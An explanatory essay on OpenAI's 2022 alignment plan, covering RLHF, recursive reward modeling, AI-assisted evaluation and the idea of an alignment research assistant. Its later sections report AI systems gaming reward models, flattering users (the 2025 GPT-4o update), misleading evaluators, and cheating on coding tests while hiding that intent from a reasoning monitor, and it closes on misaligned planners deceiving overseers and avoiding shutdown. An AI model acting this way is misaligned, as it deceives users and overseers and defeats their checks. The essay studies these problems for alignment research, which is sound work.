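# OpenAI's 2022 alignment research approach and its alignment team's case for optimism

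## What did OpenAI's alignment team publish in 2022 and 2023?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. In *What is the alignment problem?*, Leike (2022) distinguished alignment from capability. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does that task as well as it could. A system may fail because it lacks capability, alignment or both, and an outsider often cannot tell which. Leike gave the example of a customer service representative who leaves a question unanswered, perhaps because they don't know the answer or because their employer has told them to withhold it.

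Jan Leike led the alignment team at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the GPT language models, which he had joined in early 2021 from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, described in Fortune as a single system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Between March 2022 and December 2023, Leike wrote ten essays on how people might align such a system. In August 2022, he and two colleagues, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, also signed a post on the company's website. Most of these texts share the idea that people need only align an AI system good enough to help with alignment research, and then use it to align its successors, instead of solving the whole problem themselves.

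### The texts in order

Leike's essays appeared in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He wrote every item below alone except the company post of 24 August.

- 29 March 2022: *What is the alignment problem?*, on capability, alignment, and the "hard problem" of tasks that people struggle to evaluate.
- 29 March 2022: *Why I'm excited about AI-assisted human feedback*, on AI assistants that help people judge outputs too hard to judge alone.
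- 29 March 2022: *A minimal viable product for alignment*, on building an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research.
- 8 May 2022: *What is inner alignment?*, on models that learn a goal of their own in training.
- 24 August 2022: OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), the company post by Leike, Schulman and Wu.
- 27 September 2022: *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?*, a sketch of a permanent solution, from a formal theory to tools for verifying finished systems.
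- 5 December 2022: *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike's reasons for optimism and his replies to objections.
- 19 December 2022: *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, on what alignment costs in performance, development effort and delay.
- 9 March 2023: *A proposal for importing society's values*, on using language models to work towards "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.
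- 13 September 2023: *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, on measuring whether a language model could steal a copy of itself.
- 20 December 2023: *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, on how a new line of work fitted the team's plans. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and ends up performing better than that supervisor.

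In the August post, the three researchers named three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. Leike had already argued for AI-assisted evaluation and automated research in March, so the post was mostly a company version of a plan he had published under his own name. Some of the ideas are older. Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led a reinforcement learning team, wrote *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021), a dialogue between a sceptic and an advocate of alignment research. The advocate wanted developers to fine-tune models on expert examples, optimise objectives that are hard to measure, and use the models to help people judge the results. Leike commented on drafts of the dialogue.

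The August post calls the question of whom AI systems should be aligned to important, but explicitly sets it aside. Leike took up part of the question in September, when he listed what an acceptable way of eliciting human values would need, and it is the subject of his March 2023 essay.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to pursue the research-assistant idea on a four-year deadline. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and discussed it that month in the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

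### What the team was training

Leike and his colleagues wrote about alignment while shipping products, and they drew much of their evidence from those products. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of models derived from GPT-3, the default for its API customers. Kahn reported Leike's account of why customers had found GPT-3 awkward. If asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old, instead of an explanation.

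That behaviour follows from how developers build such models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. A request for an explanation might well come from a list of such requests, so another request is a reasonable prediction. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model on a much smaller body of chosen material to change how it uses what it has learned. InstructGPT is a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.

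According to the August post, the second stage took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, and people preferred the resulting model to a pretrained model 100 times larger. They were rating answers to the sort of prompts that OpenAI's customers send. The smaller model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Leike in December 2022, though Kahn had reported 1.5 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion. InstructGPT did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on some academic language benchmarks, and the August post acknowledged that it still made things up, failed at some simple instructions and did not reliably refuse harmful requests.

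OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known product of this approach, on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had trained it too to maximise human preferences, this time as a partner in conversation. Five days later, Leike published his essay on optimism, which defended the approach.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In August 2022, OpenAI's alignment team called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its main technique for aligning deployed language models. RLHF trains a model in three steps to produce outputs that people rate highly.

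Developers first collect comparisons. They have the model write two answers to a prompt and ask a person which is better. People find this easier than writing a perfect answer or scoring an answer out of ten, and it works for qualities that nobody can define exactly, such as whether a summary is good.

Next they fit a reward model. This is a second model that learns from the human choices to give any answer a single number, its reward r. The usual formula turns two rewards into a probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other:

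P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it gives about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

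Finally, developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The purpose of the reward model is to let this step run without a person looking at the answers. Leike said InstructGPT used roughly 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, each one a single scored attempt. He added that 300,000 was few enough for people to have labelled them all by hand.

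In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike described the full process that OpenAI and its competitors used at the time. Before the comparisons, developers collect prompts and have people write example answers for the language model to imitate. After the reinforcement learning, they have people evaluate the result. The process took about nine months for GPT-3. By December 2022 the team could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse data and code.

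### Where the training signal can go wrong

RLHF depends on the reward model, and the essays use a few terms for the ways that model or the training around it can fail.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops reflecting what it was meant to measure once people optimise it hard. Leike's example was universities, where citation and paper counts have lost much of their value as signs of good research. A reward model is also a measure, used in place of human judgment, and reinforcement learning is a powerful search for answers that score well, including those that score well for bad reasons. Schulman's advocate had warned in 2021 that smarter models would get better at this, for example by seeming insightful when they weren't. Leike accepted the point too, and held that a metric can be useful for a while but that developers must replace it before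 it stops working.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it is used in later. It can be harmless. InstructGPT, for example, was trained to follow instructions mostly in English but also followed them in other languages. But a reward model trained only on short answers to customers' questions may score a legal contract or a long proof badly, and its output may not reveal that the scores have become unreliable.

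Outer alignment means giving a model a training objective that matches what people want. In RLHF, this depends largely on whether the reward model's scores follow human intent. Leike described outer alignment as the main focus of his research.

Inner misalignment occurs when a model learns a goal in training that differs from the intended one and pursues it in new situations. This can happen even with a sound reward model, because two different goals can earn the same rewards throughout training and lead to different behavior only after a distribution shift.

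The concern behind the second term was already a few years old. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had coined "mesa-optimization" for the case where a trained model is itself an optimiser, searching for ways to reach some objective. They thanked Leike, among others, for comments. In his May 2022 essay, he restated the problem in reinforcement learning terms, with a more exact definition than the one given here.

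### Whom the August post spoke for

The post is in the safety section of OpenAI's website and uses "we" throughout to mean the company. It names two research areas in which "OpenAI is currently underinvested" and commits the organisation to sharing its alignment research when it is safe to do so. Leike's newsletter is personal, and on LessWrong, a discussion site where he answered critics, he said his opinions were his own and not necessarily his employer's. Yet he opened the December essay by describing "OpenAI's approach", and readers treated his essays as a commentary on the post.

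Outsiders disagreed about how much authority OpenAI's plan had. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit long known for warning of catastrophe from advanced AI, treated it as the company's own plan. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, signed by their colleague Rob, relayed their "strong support" for OpenAI's decision to publish a plan "as an organization", although both men disagreed with the plan itself. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had one, though Rob noted that nobody had checked with either. When asked in the same thread about MIRI's own alignment plan, a staff member answered that it did not currently have one.

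A commenter in that thread doubted in December 2022 that OpenAI's leadership endorsed the post as a strategy. The post did not address the possibility that its authors' own work would also make AI more capable, and the commenter thought the company's leaders would have noticed such a large gap. The commenter, who admitted to having no inside knowledge, chose to read the post as the view of the alignment team alone, a team with no say over what the rest of OpenAI built.

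The post can be read that way. Leike, Schulman and Wu say what the team will research and why, but they set no budget or deadline and name no condition under which OpenAI would hold back a more capable model. The post is very good evidence of what the alignment team believed in 2022, but weak evidence of what the company had committed to do. Sutskever was leading the Superalignment team a year later, which shows that the idea had support near the top by then, but is little evidence of how much support it had in August 2022.

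Leike replied in the thread that he would be "very excited" to see more critiques, and pointed readers to his essay on optimism, which he did not expect to persuade most of them. Among his critics, Yudkowsky and Soares were the most pessimistic. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, answered the post with a list of three essays he had already written, beginning with *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Paul Christiano was closer to Leike and partly sympathetic. He had worked on learning from human preferences at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment. Leike thanked him in December for discussion and feedback.

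## How was the three-part approach meant to work?

The three parts of OpenAI's August 2022 plan build on one another. The team would use human feedback to train models on work that people can judge. It would then train some of those models to help people judge harder work. People could use that help to judge alignment research written by AI. A flaw in the feedback would therefore affect the research too.

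### Training on human feedback

Leike, Schulman and Wu did not expect RLHF alone to align AGI. They saw a fundamental limitation in its assumption that people can accurately evaluate what the model does. That assumption was easier to meet at the time, because OpenAI's customers mostly asked for things that people could easily check, and its models weren't smarter than the people checking them. They still wanted to perfect RLHF because the later parts of the approach reuse it.

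Leike drew this as a graph in early 2023, in the Stanford CS25 lecture *Language and Human Alignment*. One line shows the difficulty of tasks AI can do, which rises with AI progress, and the other shows the difficulty of tasks people can reliably evaluate, which stays flat because people don't get better as AI does. Beyond the point where the lines cross, evaluators can't tell whether an answer is right, and training starts to reward answers that only look right.

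The team's evidence for this part came from tasks that people could still judge. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games and simulated robots in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. People watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the clip closer to what they wanted. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train an agent, which didn't see the game's score. The agent learned to play several games well, although people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. Leike recalled in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that he had thought it reasonably likely the method wouldn't really work.

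A follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues on nine Atari games had more mixed results, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reported in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The learned reward tracked the real score closely in games such as Beamrider and Q*bert, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it, the agent's learned reward kept rising while its real score plummeted. Leike and colleagues recommended collecting fresh feedback during training so that people can correct such loopholes, but they also called this kind of gaming possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

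In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected more than 60,000 human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. People preferred its summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. Leike considered this the first convincing proof that RLHF could teach a language model a goal nobody can define precisely. But when the researchers optimised harder against the reward model, the predicted reward kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

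The InstructGPT result impressed Leike most. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, so Leike's figure of roughly 50,000 comparisons probably counts ranking tasks, not pairs. The researchers then tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training.

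Leike wrote that even a fivefold gain in effective model size would have amazed him, and InstructGPT's gain was more than a hundredfold, at little cost. People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 examples in the prompt. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

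These results are between four and nine years old, and they show that RLHF worked well where people could judge the answers. But the judgments were noisy. Two of InstructGPT's contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves. None of the studies tested what happens when a task is too hard for the evaluators, the problem that the second part of the plan addresses.

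### Recursive reward modeling, step by step

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling (RRM) in 2018, when Leike worked at DeepMind. In RRM, developers train an AI assistant on a task that people can judge, use it to help people judge a harder task, and train a new model on those assisted judgments.

Suppose a model has to write several thousand lines of code to change how an online shop stores its payments. Leike told the Stanford students that nobody could find all the flaws in a large body of code, which might even contain a hidden back door. But a person who is shown a bug can usually confirm it. RRM would use this difference between finding bugs and confirming them.

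1. Developers train an assistant on small cases. It points out flaws in programs a page or two long, a person checks whether each flaw is real, and RLHF makes the assistant better at finding real ones.
2. A second model, the coder, writes the payment change. The assistant searches it and reports, say, that two functions can overwrite the same record and that one path skips a permission check.
3. The person looks at both places. They confirm the overwriting problem, reject the other complaint as mistaken, and decide whether this version is better than another one the coder wrote.
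4. Developers fit a reward model to many such decisions. It learns to score large changes as a person with an assistant would.
5. Developers train the coder against the reward model, and it produces fewer flaws of the kind the assistant exposes.
6. Developers train the improved coder as an assistant for something harder, such as reviewing a redesign of all the shop's software. People check its reports as in step 1, and the cycle starts again.

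In the notation of the 2018 paper, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate agent A(k). The two agents do different tasks, but they may be copies of the same model, and developers may train them together. The assisting agent can help in ways other than finding faults, such as summarising a long document or examining the other agent's internal workings.

Leike and colleagues explained the logic with a formula. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for a piece of work x that passes the person's check φ, written ∃x φ(x), or "there is an x for which φ holds". With an assistant this becomes

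∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which, if the assistant's job is to object, means that there is a piece of work x that stands up to every objection y. The coder supplies x and the assistant supplies the most serious y it can find. The person then checks whether this x stands up to this y. Each further assistant adds another "there is" or "for every", and mathematicians can write basically every statement they care about with a finite number of these. But the person only ever checks the objections an assistant has raised, so RRM depends on the assistant finding the serious flaws and reporting them.

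It also needs the help to be easier to judge than the work itself, which isn't always possible. In a later paper that Leike co-wrote, OpenAI researchers gave the example of a proposal for solving climate change. Judging it may mean answering hard economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate. People must also divide up the evaluation without leaving gaps. If nobody assesses how fast the payment code runs, training may make it faster or slower.

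Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate. If, for illustration, each round preserved 95% of what the previous round got right, about 77% would remain after five rounds. The researchers hoped to make training self-correcting, perhaps by using several agents or by training some to look for mistakes. If the error stayed bounded, one could argue that each agent is aligned because the one before it was, as in a proof by induction.

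*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes outer from inner alignment. Outer alignment requires enough feedback to keep the reward model accurate in the situations the agent encounters, and better assistants help mainly with this. Inner alignment depends on how well people can use transparency tools to prevent deceptive behaviour in both the agent and the reward model.

### How it differs from debate and iterated amplification

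The August post names debate and iterated amplification alongside RRM as techniques for scaling up human oversight. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI players take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides who wins. Training relies on the truth being easier to argue for than a lie. In RRM, a person judges a piece of work with help from an assistant, which can supply a summary or a test result as well as an objection and doesn't have to oppose anyone. If the assistant's only job is to raise the strongest objection, the setup comes close to a one-move debate.

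In the imitation version of iterated amplification, a model learns to copy the way an expert reasons. Leike and colleagues illustrated this with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert would ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them, then combine the answers. The model learns to break questions down in the same way and uses copies of itself to answer the parts. Under RRM, people break down only the evaluation, and the agent may reach its answer in any way.

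That freedom was the main attraction for Leike. An imitator struggles to surpass the person it copies, but an agent trained on judgments can find a solution its judges would not have thought of. He also argued that imitation doesn't use the principle that checking work is easier than producing it. However, people may understand less about how an agent trained on judgments reached its result. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that imitating experts aims to produce more interpretable and trustworthy agents than RRM does.

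Researchers use the terms differently, and some treat RRM as a kind of iterated amplification, in which the assistant amplifies the person and RLHF passes the improved judgment on to the next model.

### Did AI assistance help people evaluate?

By August 2022, the team had several prototypes. One model summarised books, and its chapter summaries helped people judge the summary of the whole book. Another browsed the web and supplied quotes and links so people could check its factual claims. The team was also assembling programming tasks that people would struggle to evaluate reliably without assistance. Its best measurement of how much assistance helps came from a study of written criticism.

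In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Some worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms written by a model. The summaries came from the same model, from a person writing honestly, or from that person deliberately including a flaw that was hard to spot.

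Assisted evaluators found about 50% more flaws. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted evaluators. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted evaluators', so the extra criticisms weren't just noise. Assistance also made evaluators harsher. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Ratings from unassisted people, which RLHF usually relies on, had probably been too generous.

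The result increased Leike's optimism about RRM "a lot", because the model helped people even though it was no better than them at the task and the task wasn't hard for them. He acknowledged that the evaluators may just have been careless. Saunders and colleagues were more cautious. People needed at most ten minutes to judge a summary, many of the extra flaws were minor, and people wrote more helpful criticisms than the model did. The study also left out the later steps of RRM, because nobody used the assisted judgments to train a better summariser. People, rather than an AI system, had planted the misleading flaws, and a model trained to get bad work past both the evaluator and the assistant would be a harder test.

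### The discriminator-critique gap

An assistant that detects a flaw but doesn't point it out is of limited use. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this problem with what Leike called the discriminator-critique gap, or DC gap. Developers train the same pretrained model as a discriminator, which predicts whether an answer contains a flaw, and as a critic, which describes the flaw. If the discriminator were right about 90 answers in 100 and the critic identified the flaw correctly in 70, the gap would be 20 points.

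The researchers measured this less directly, by having the model write two answers to the same question and then picking one in two ways. One was to take the answer that the discriminator rated better. The other was to take the answer whose written criticism people considered less serious. If the discriminator picks better answers, it is using information that the criticisms leave out.

The discriminator did better than the critic on summaries and a logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension questions. The gap on summaries stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, and there was no consistent trend on the other tasks. Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models may still have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate".

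Leike read the same result more hopefully in December 2022. He would have expected a larger gap if models held back much of what they could detect, and the team had since failed to produce a clean example of such a gap on toy tasks or on a code dataset made for the purpose. He trusted the discriminator because its training should find any simple pattern in the model's internal activity that separates good answers from bad ones, and he thought it would be very difficult for a model to hide knowledge from this process. A small gap therefore suggested that an assistant would report most of what it could detect.

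But he found it worrying that the gap did not shrink with model size. RRM relies on assistants becoming more useful as models improve. If larger models detect subtler flaws but the gap stays the same, developers can't count on scale alone to make assistants report more of the flaws they detect.

The measured gap can be too large or too small. A discriminator may learn to recognise a careless writer's style and mark the answer down without detecting any specific flaw, which makes the gap look larger. The critic can make it look smaller by guessing, because people check its criticisms before they count. A small gap is good evidence that a model isn't withholding much, but weak evidence that its reviews are complete, because flaws that neither the discriminator nor the critic can detect don't affect the gap.

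### Training AI systems to do alignment research

In the third part, the team wanted AI systems to eventually do most of the alignment research, including conceiving and carrying out studies and developing better techniques, while people spent more of their time reviewing the results. Leike, Schulman and Wu thought that future versions of InstructGPT, the browsing model WebGPT and the programming model Codex could be a starting point, though none was capable enough in 2022. They planned to give outside researchers access to a useful model once they had one. Leike's March 2022 essay calls such a model an alignment MVP (minimal viable product).

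Leike wanted to train such an assistant in the same way as InstructGPT, with alignment researchers saying which of its outputs they preferred, so the third part depends on the first. It also depends on the second because of a problem Leike raised in the Stanford CS25 lecture. A model trained with RLHF alone to write alignment proposals might produce one that looks good to researchers but would create a misaligned system if used. Researchers might also fail to recognise a brilliant idea. In both cases, he wanted AI assistants to set out a proposal's strengths and weaknesses and suggest experiments.

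Any improvements would feed back into the first two parts through better reward models and better assistants, which could speed up progress considerably. But a mistake that researchers and assistants both missed could also end up in the training of the next system.

### Five limitations the team acknowledged

Leike, Schulman and Wu ended OpenAI's post with five limitations, in this order:

- The plan puts too little emphasis on robustness (keeping a system reliable under unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model).
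- AI assistance could amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.
- Aligning AGI probably involves very different problems from aligning current systems. If AI progress is discontinuous, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.
- The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with creating a good training signal, although developers will need one anyway.
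- The least capable models that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous without proper alignment.

The first two limitations apply directly to RRM. Detecting deception requires the transparency tools that *AI Alignment* describes under inner alignment, which come from interpretability research. Leike and colleagues had warned about amplification in 2018, when they described errors growing from one agent to the next. If an assistant consistently overlooks slow code, the coder learns that slow code is acceptable, and the next assistant is developed from that coder.

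The fifth would undermine the whole strategy, because if useful research assistants are dangerous, people have to solve most of the alignment problem before they can get any help with it. The team gave no estimate of how likely this was.

### Did models learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear?

In the August post, the three researchers warned that models might learn to please their human evaluators at the expense of the truth. They expected this to become a problem once tasks were too hard for people to judge. OpenAI encountered a simpler version of the problem in ordinary conversation.

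On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), it wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and the other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

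Leike had told the Stanford students that developers obviously shouldn't just train on whatever feedback people give through the product. He was answering a question about groups who might manipulate the system on purpose, but in 2025 ordinary users caused trouble without trying to.

The case supports the warning, though not the team's explanation for it. Users could judge these answers well, and many recognised the flattery once they had seen enough of it, but the individual ratings had still rewarded it. An assistant that pointed out flattery might not have prevented the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because its other evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked it. OpenAI later called that decision wrong.

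*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) came closer to what the team had predicted. Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading comprehension questions and programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing people, but not at getting the answers right. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead. The evaluators were short of time and had no AI help, so the study shows why the plan needed its second part, but it doesn't test whether that part works.

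McAleese, Leike and colleagues tested it on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They used RLHF to train critics based on GPT-4, partly on programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. For mistakes that a model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the critics' reviews to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than the reviewers did, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. This result was much stronger than the 2022 study's, and the task was closer to the work the plan was meant for. But the critics sometimes reported bugs that weren't there. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, so by then people helped mostly by removing false alarms.

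A good reviewer may become less reliable when developers train a model against its verdicts. OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used GPT-4o to read a more capable model's written reasoning as it worked on programming tasks, and GPT-4o was good at catching the model cheating, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. They then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that GPT-4o flagged. After enough training, the model often stopped mentioning its intention to cheat but still cheated. RRM might do better than this fixed monitor, because people would keep checking the assistant's reports and developers would keep retraining the assistant. But RRM also trains a model against an AI reviewer's findings, and a model that learned to hide flaws from the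 reviewer would earn the same reward as one that fixed them.

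## Why was a limited AI research assistant thought to be enough?

In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike wrote that humanity can currently solve only a tiny part of all possible problems. A permanent solution to alignment might lie outside that part, so researchers who try to solve the whole problem themselves might be attempting something they can't do. He proposed the smaller goal of building a "sufficiently aligned AI system that accelerates alignment research to align more capable AI ...".

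In the software business, a "minimal viable product" is the simplest version of a product that customers can use and developers can improve. Leike thought that using each system to help align the next could eventually lead to a full solution, if one exists, and he didn't mind whether people or machines found it.

### What Leike expected from the assistant

The assistant wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts. Leike pointed out that machines work much faster than people and can try more things in parallel. He asked readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model, and then the best of 1,000,000.

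If one idea in 10,000 is valuable, a hundred ideas have only about a 1% chance of including one, while a million would include about 100. But researchers would still have to find those 100, and if they wrongly approved 1% of the bad ideas, they would also accept about 10,000 bad ones. Producing ideas in bulk is therefore useful only if research is much easier to check than to produce, as Leike believed it was.

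He also thought AI systems could make up for a shortage of researchers. In 2022, his team had more projects it was excited about than people to work on them. If AI systems did more of the research, an organisation could make more alignment progress by paying for more computing power.

Leike did not assume that people would have any fundamentally new ideas about alignment. He thought RLHF and RRM might be enough to train the assistant if people could recognise a good proposal, perhaps with help from a trusted AI. He suggested starting with models that write code and a language model trained on alignment papers and online discussions. He acknowledged that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment.

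### What a permanent solution would take

Leike described the larger goal six months later, in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* Alignment research could stay ahead of AI capabilities from one generation of systems to the next, or researchers could find a solution that works for every system, however capable. He expected them to try to stay ahead until they found a permanent solution, but he didn't know whether either was possible. A permanent solution would have four parts:

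- a mathematical theory that defines exactly what it means for a system to be aligned, even on tasks its user can't understand
- an adequate process for finding out what people value
- training techniques that make a system fully aligned
- tools for proving that a finished system meets the definition

Leike thought the theory or the proof would probably be the hardest part. For a model the size of GPT-3, the statement to be proved would take up at least 175 gigabytes, and the proof would have to cover roughly 10^10,000 possible inputs. In 2022, the best methods could verify only limited properties of small image classifiers. Leike also wasn't sure how to approach the theory.

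Building the assistant requires only better training techniques, and developers have to align it just well enough to do more alignment research "without causing harm or grabbing power". Leike expected much of the remaining work to be feasible only with significant automation, so his plan postpones the hardest parts until AI systems can help with them.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the December essay, *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, worried that although a narrow assistant may be fairly easy to evaluate, AGI won't be narrow. The commenter asked how researchers would tell progress towards aligned AI from work that merely "looks good to alignment researchers".

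### Why the assistant should be easier to align

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike compared the assistant with a general-purpose AI agent that acts in the world as a chief executive does. He gave six reasons why the assistant should be noticeably easier to align:

- It can be imperfectly aligned. It can leave out some flaws in a proposal if researchers have another way to find them, and they can throw away anything they can't rigorously evaluate.
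- Its skills can be narrow. It has to exceed human level in only a few fields, and developers could deliberately damage its knowledge of others as a precaution.
- It can work under restrictions. It doesn't need an internet connection, contact with many people or permission to run arbitrary code.
- It needs little agency. It doesn't have to set its own goals or pursue goals over long periods, so developers don't have to train it on long-term results in the real world.
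- It needs no persistent memory. Developers can train it on the background knowledge and supply the details of each task, instead of letting it decide what to remember.
- It can be expensive to run, because it isn't competing with less aligned systems for customers.

Leike expected the restrictions to add some safety margin for a while, but not to hold a very smart system that wanted to escape. The limits on agency and memory address a different danger, that a system will make and carry out plans of its own. Short, separate tasks give it little opportunity to do so, and developers who never train on long-term results don't directly reward long-term planning.

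But he also wanted researchers to examine this assistant's output more closely than that of other systems, because its work would shape the next generation of AI and a misaligned assistant could use that influence to gain power.

These restrictions suit some kinds of research better than others. An assistant can propose ideas or look for holes in an argument without running code. However, Leike wrote in the same essay that his team spent most of its time looking at data, writing code, training models and studying plots. An assistant that took over this work would have to run code, as today's coding agents do. Developers who want to automate more of the research therefore have to drop more of the restrictions.

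### How expensive could the assistant be?

An alignment tax is the extra cost of making a system aligned. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularising the term. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike distinguished between lost performance, development cost and delay before release. He guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3.

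Leike measured the alignment tax, the performance a model loses by being aligned, as the extra computing power needed to make up for the loss. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model's single answer, it uses twice the computing power, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten and only one on the rest, the three extra answers make the tax 30%. Leike put this second example at 40% because he counted all four answers.

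Researchers would impose such a tax whenever they refused to accept the assistant's claims without evidence. In the December essay, Leike imagined a model whose code relies on a particular number being prime. If the model can't provide evidence for this, reviewers have to discard the code, even if the model is right, and perhaps use a much slower alternative. The same rule keeps out a bug that a deceptive model has hidden in the code.

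Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 was released with tighter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people used those rivals, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

A research assistant doesn't have to compete for customers, so Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. In his example, alignment work would cost 1% as much as developing the new AI system before any tax. A 1,000% tax would add another 10%, for a total of 11%. A hundredfold cost would make the alignment work as expensive as the new system itself, so his argument depended on the untaxed cost being small. He also warned that the losses would compound if each generation of aligned systems had a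 much higher tax than the one before.

If researchers instead needed a fixed amount of work to find a permanent solution, the tax would matter only if it pushed the total work beyond what humanity could do in time.

Leike was more worried about delay. If alignment research couldn't keep up with capabilities, people would have to slow down or pause AI progress, which he called a very difficult coordination problem. He therefore wanted to start building research assistants as early as possible. Although an assistant doesn't compete for customers, it does use computers that the company could otherwise use to build or sell more capable models. The 11% in his example is feasible only if a company is willing to spend it.

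### Does good research require dangerous planning?

In August 2022, Leike and his colleagues acknowledged that even the least capable assistants that would be useful might already be too dangerous. Leike attributed one form of this objection to researchers at MIRI and people close to them. They hold that good alignment research takes "consequentialist reasoning", which means predicting the results of different actions and working out which of them achieve a goal. In their view, an AI that couldn't reason this way would miss important things about how more capable systems behave and seek power.

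Planning ability is dangerous when combined with inner misalignment, because a system that plans well can use that skill for whatever goal it has learned. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so a good enough planner with a misaligned goal would have a reason to deceive its overseers and the ability to do it.

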